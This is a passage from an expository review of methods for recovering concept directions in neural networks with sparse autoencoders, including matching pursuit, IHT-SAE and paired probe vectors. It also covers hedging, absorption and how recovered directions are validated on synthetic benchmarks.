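Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in the language model Gemma-2-2b by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly represented concepts, their decoder vectors should shift along the new latents' directions. The vectors shifted along those directions more than random directions would explain. The effect was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536.

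Wider autoencoders have a different problem, called absorption. A latent for American cities may stop responding to New York once New York has a latent of its own. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by making smaller groups of latents reconstruct the embedding by themselves, but hedging is worse in these small groups.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about narrow autoencoders. They prove that if every concept sometimes occurs without each of the others, a nearly optimal narrow autoencoder recovers any concept that is sufficiently more frequent than all the concepts beyond the autoencoder's capacity combined. The two results are compatible, because hedging is slight when the omitted concept is rare. If one animal in 40 is a dog, the best tilt in the example is 1.5 degrees. But a language model may have very many rare concepts, and their combined frequency could be large.

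### Subtracting what is already explained

A standard encoder has trouble with overlap even when it has the right directions, because it computes all its latents in one step. If the vectors for "red" and "round" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses these same vectors, an embedding with one unit of redness and no roundness gives readings of 1 for red and 0.6 for round. Matched readouts could correct this pair, but they cannot correct all concepts once there are more concepts than dimensions. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that encoding in one step therefore favours nearly orthogonal directions, whatever the network's own directions are.

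Their alternative uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing:

1. Start with the whole embedding as the residual.
2. Find the decoder vector that has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Record that inner product as the latent's value, and subtract the matching multiple of the decoder vector from the residual.
4. Repeat with what is left.

For the purely red embedding, the first step removes everything, so "round" correctly stays at 0. The method is less accurate when both concepts are present. With two units of redness and one of roundness, the embedding is (2.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit first assigns 2.6 to red, which leaves (0, 0.8), and then assigns 0.64 to round. It detects both concepts but gets both values wrong, because the first step counts part of the roundness as redness.

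Costa and colleagues found that matching-pursuit autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits learned directions that overlapped more than those of standard autoencoders, but the directions they used for any one image overlapped less. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested how well autoencoders recovered the directions of 20 artificial concepts arranged as parents and children. Standard autoencoders aligned child concepts with their parents. Matryoshka autoencoders kept parents and children apart but introduced negative overlap between siblings. Only matching-pursuit autoencoders recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations, and they did so when overlap was low to moderate but not when it was higher.

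It also reconstructed embeddings from four image encoders better than other autoencoders with the same number of active latents, but better reconstruction can come from the wrong directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial embeddings built from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the concepts. Matching pursuit reconstructed these embeddings best but recovered the concepts poorly. Reducing the number of dimensions, which increases overlap, improved its reconstruction but worsened its recovery. A flexible encoder can apparently fit an embedding by exploiting chance overlaps between directions.

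Vompa's IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, revises all the latents together instead of fixing them one by one. It starts with the output of a standard encoder and repeats the update

$$\hat z \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_s\big(\hat z + \eta\,\hat A^\top(x-\hat A\hat z)\big),$$

where Top_s keeps the s largest values, any negative values then become zero, and training sets the step size η. In the last example, starting from the one-step readings of 2.6 and 2.2, ten updates with a step size of 0.5 give 1.97 and 1.03, close to the true values of 2 and 1.

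Vompa compared the encoders on CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, allowing 32 latents per embedding. The loss columns show how much the network's error increases when the reconstruction replaces the embedding.

| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 updates | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 updates | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
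| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

More updates made IHT-SAE worse on Qwen, where matching pursuit did best by a wide margin. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's lead to a few Qwen latents with very large values, which suit a method that removes the largest contribution first. Every encoder explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen, even though the encoders differed in added loss. These comparisons do not test whether the directions are the true ones. Vompa did test recovery on artificial data, but chose the active concepts at random, without the correlations that cause hedging.

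### Learning probe and representation vectors as a pair

All these autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the whole embedding, including parts that may be noise. Doumanoglou and colleagues propose a method without that goal. For each concept, it learns a probe vector and a threshold to classify whether an image patch contains the concept, favouring solutions in which each patch contains few concepts. It then estimates the representation vectors from the embeddings and these classifications, extending the pattern estimate for a single concept to several. Wrong classifications could therefore distort the representation vectors, much as wrong labels distort joint regression.

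The method also uses the network's weights to adjust the directions so that embeddings with uncertain concept detections also produce uncertain network predictions. This favours concepts that affect the output. In three of four cases, the method improved interpretability measures over an earlier way of using the weights, by up to 23%. On artificial data, Doumanoglou and colleagues recovered the true pairs of vectors where earlier methods failed. Unlike sparse autoencoders, the method does not need many more concepts than dimensions.

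### Checking directions when the true concepts are unknown

Researchers have no list of the true directions in a real network, so they must check each method indirectly. Leemann and colleagues applied DMA to a bird classifier and compared its directions with human annotations. One direction ran from black birds to white ones. Comparison with annotations can confirm directions that match a known attribute but cannot assess the rest. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested their representation vectors with activation maximisation, which searches for inputs that produce a chosen response in the network.

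Peng and colleagues tested whether directions recur across autoencoders, which requires no known concepts. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on embeddings from two large text models. About 70% of the decoder vectors in an autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger autoencoders, which had up to 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. However, a cosine of 0.7 counted as a match. An equal mixture of two orthogonal concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so a mixed direction could still match a direction for one concept alone. The same mixtures could also recur if the training objective favours them, though agreement across different texts makes this less likely.

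A latent can closely match a concept's direction without detecting the concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined two autoencoders trained on artificial data, one of which was deliberately degraded. In the degraded autoencoder, 17 of 22 matched latents were never active for their concept, including one whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true direction. Across both autoencoders, cosine similarity correlated at 0.66 with a measure of how specifically switching off the latent affected its concept.

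Artificial data allow a direct check. In SynthSAEBench, as in language models, Matryoshka autoencoders detect concepts well despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes beat autoencoders. The best autoencoder reached an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent concepts. Stronger correlations between concepts slightly improved reconstruction but worsened detection, as expected from hedging.

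Failure on such data is more informative than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the embeddings to follow the linear model exactly, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real network, whose embeddings follow that model only roughly. A method that succeeds may still fail on real embeddings, partly because the benchmark's directions are random. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, words that occur together also have overlapping vectors, so correlation and overlap affect the same pairs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* comes closer to this by using a small tree of concepts in which related concepts can have similar directions. Matching pursuit stopped recovering them accurately when the overlap was high.
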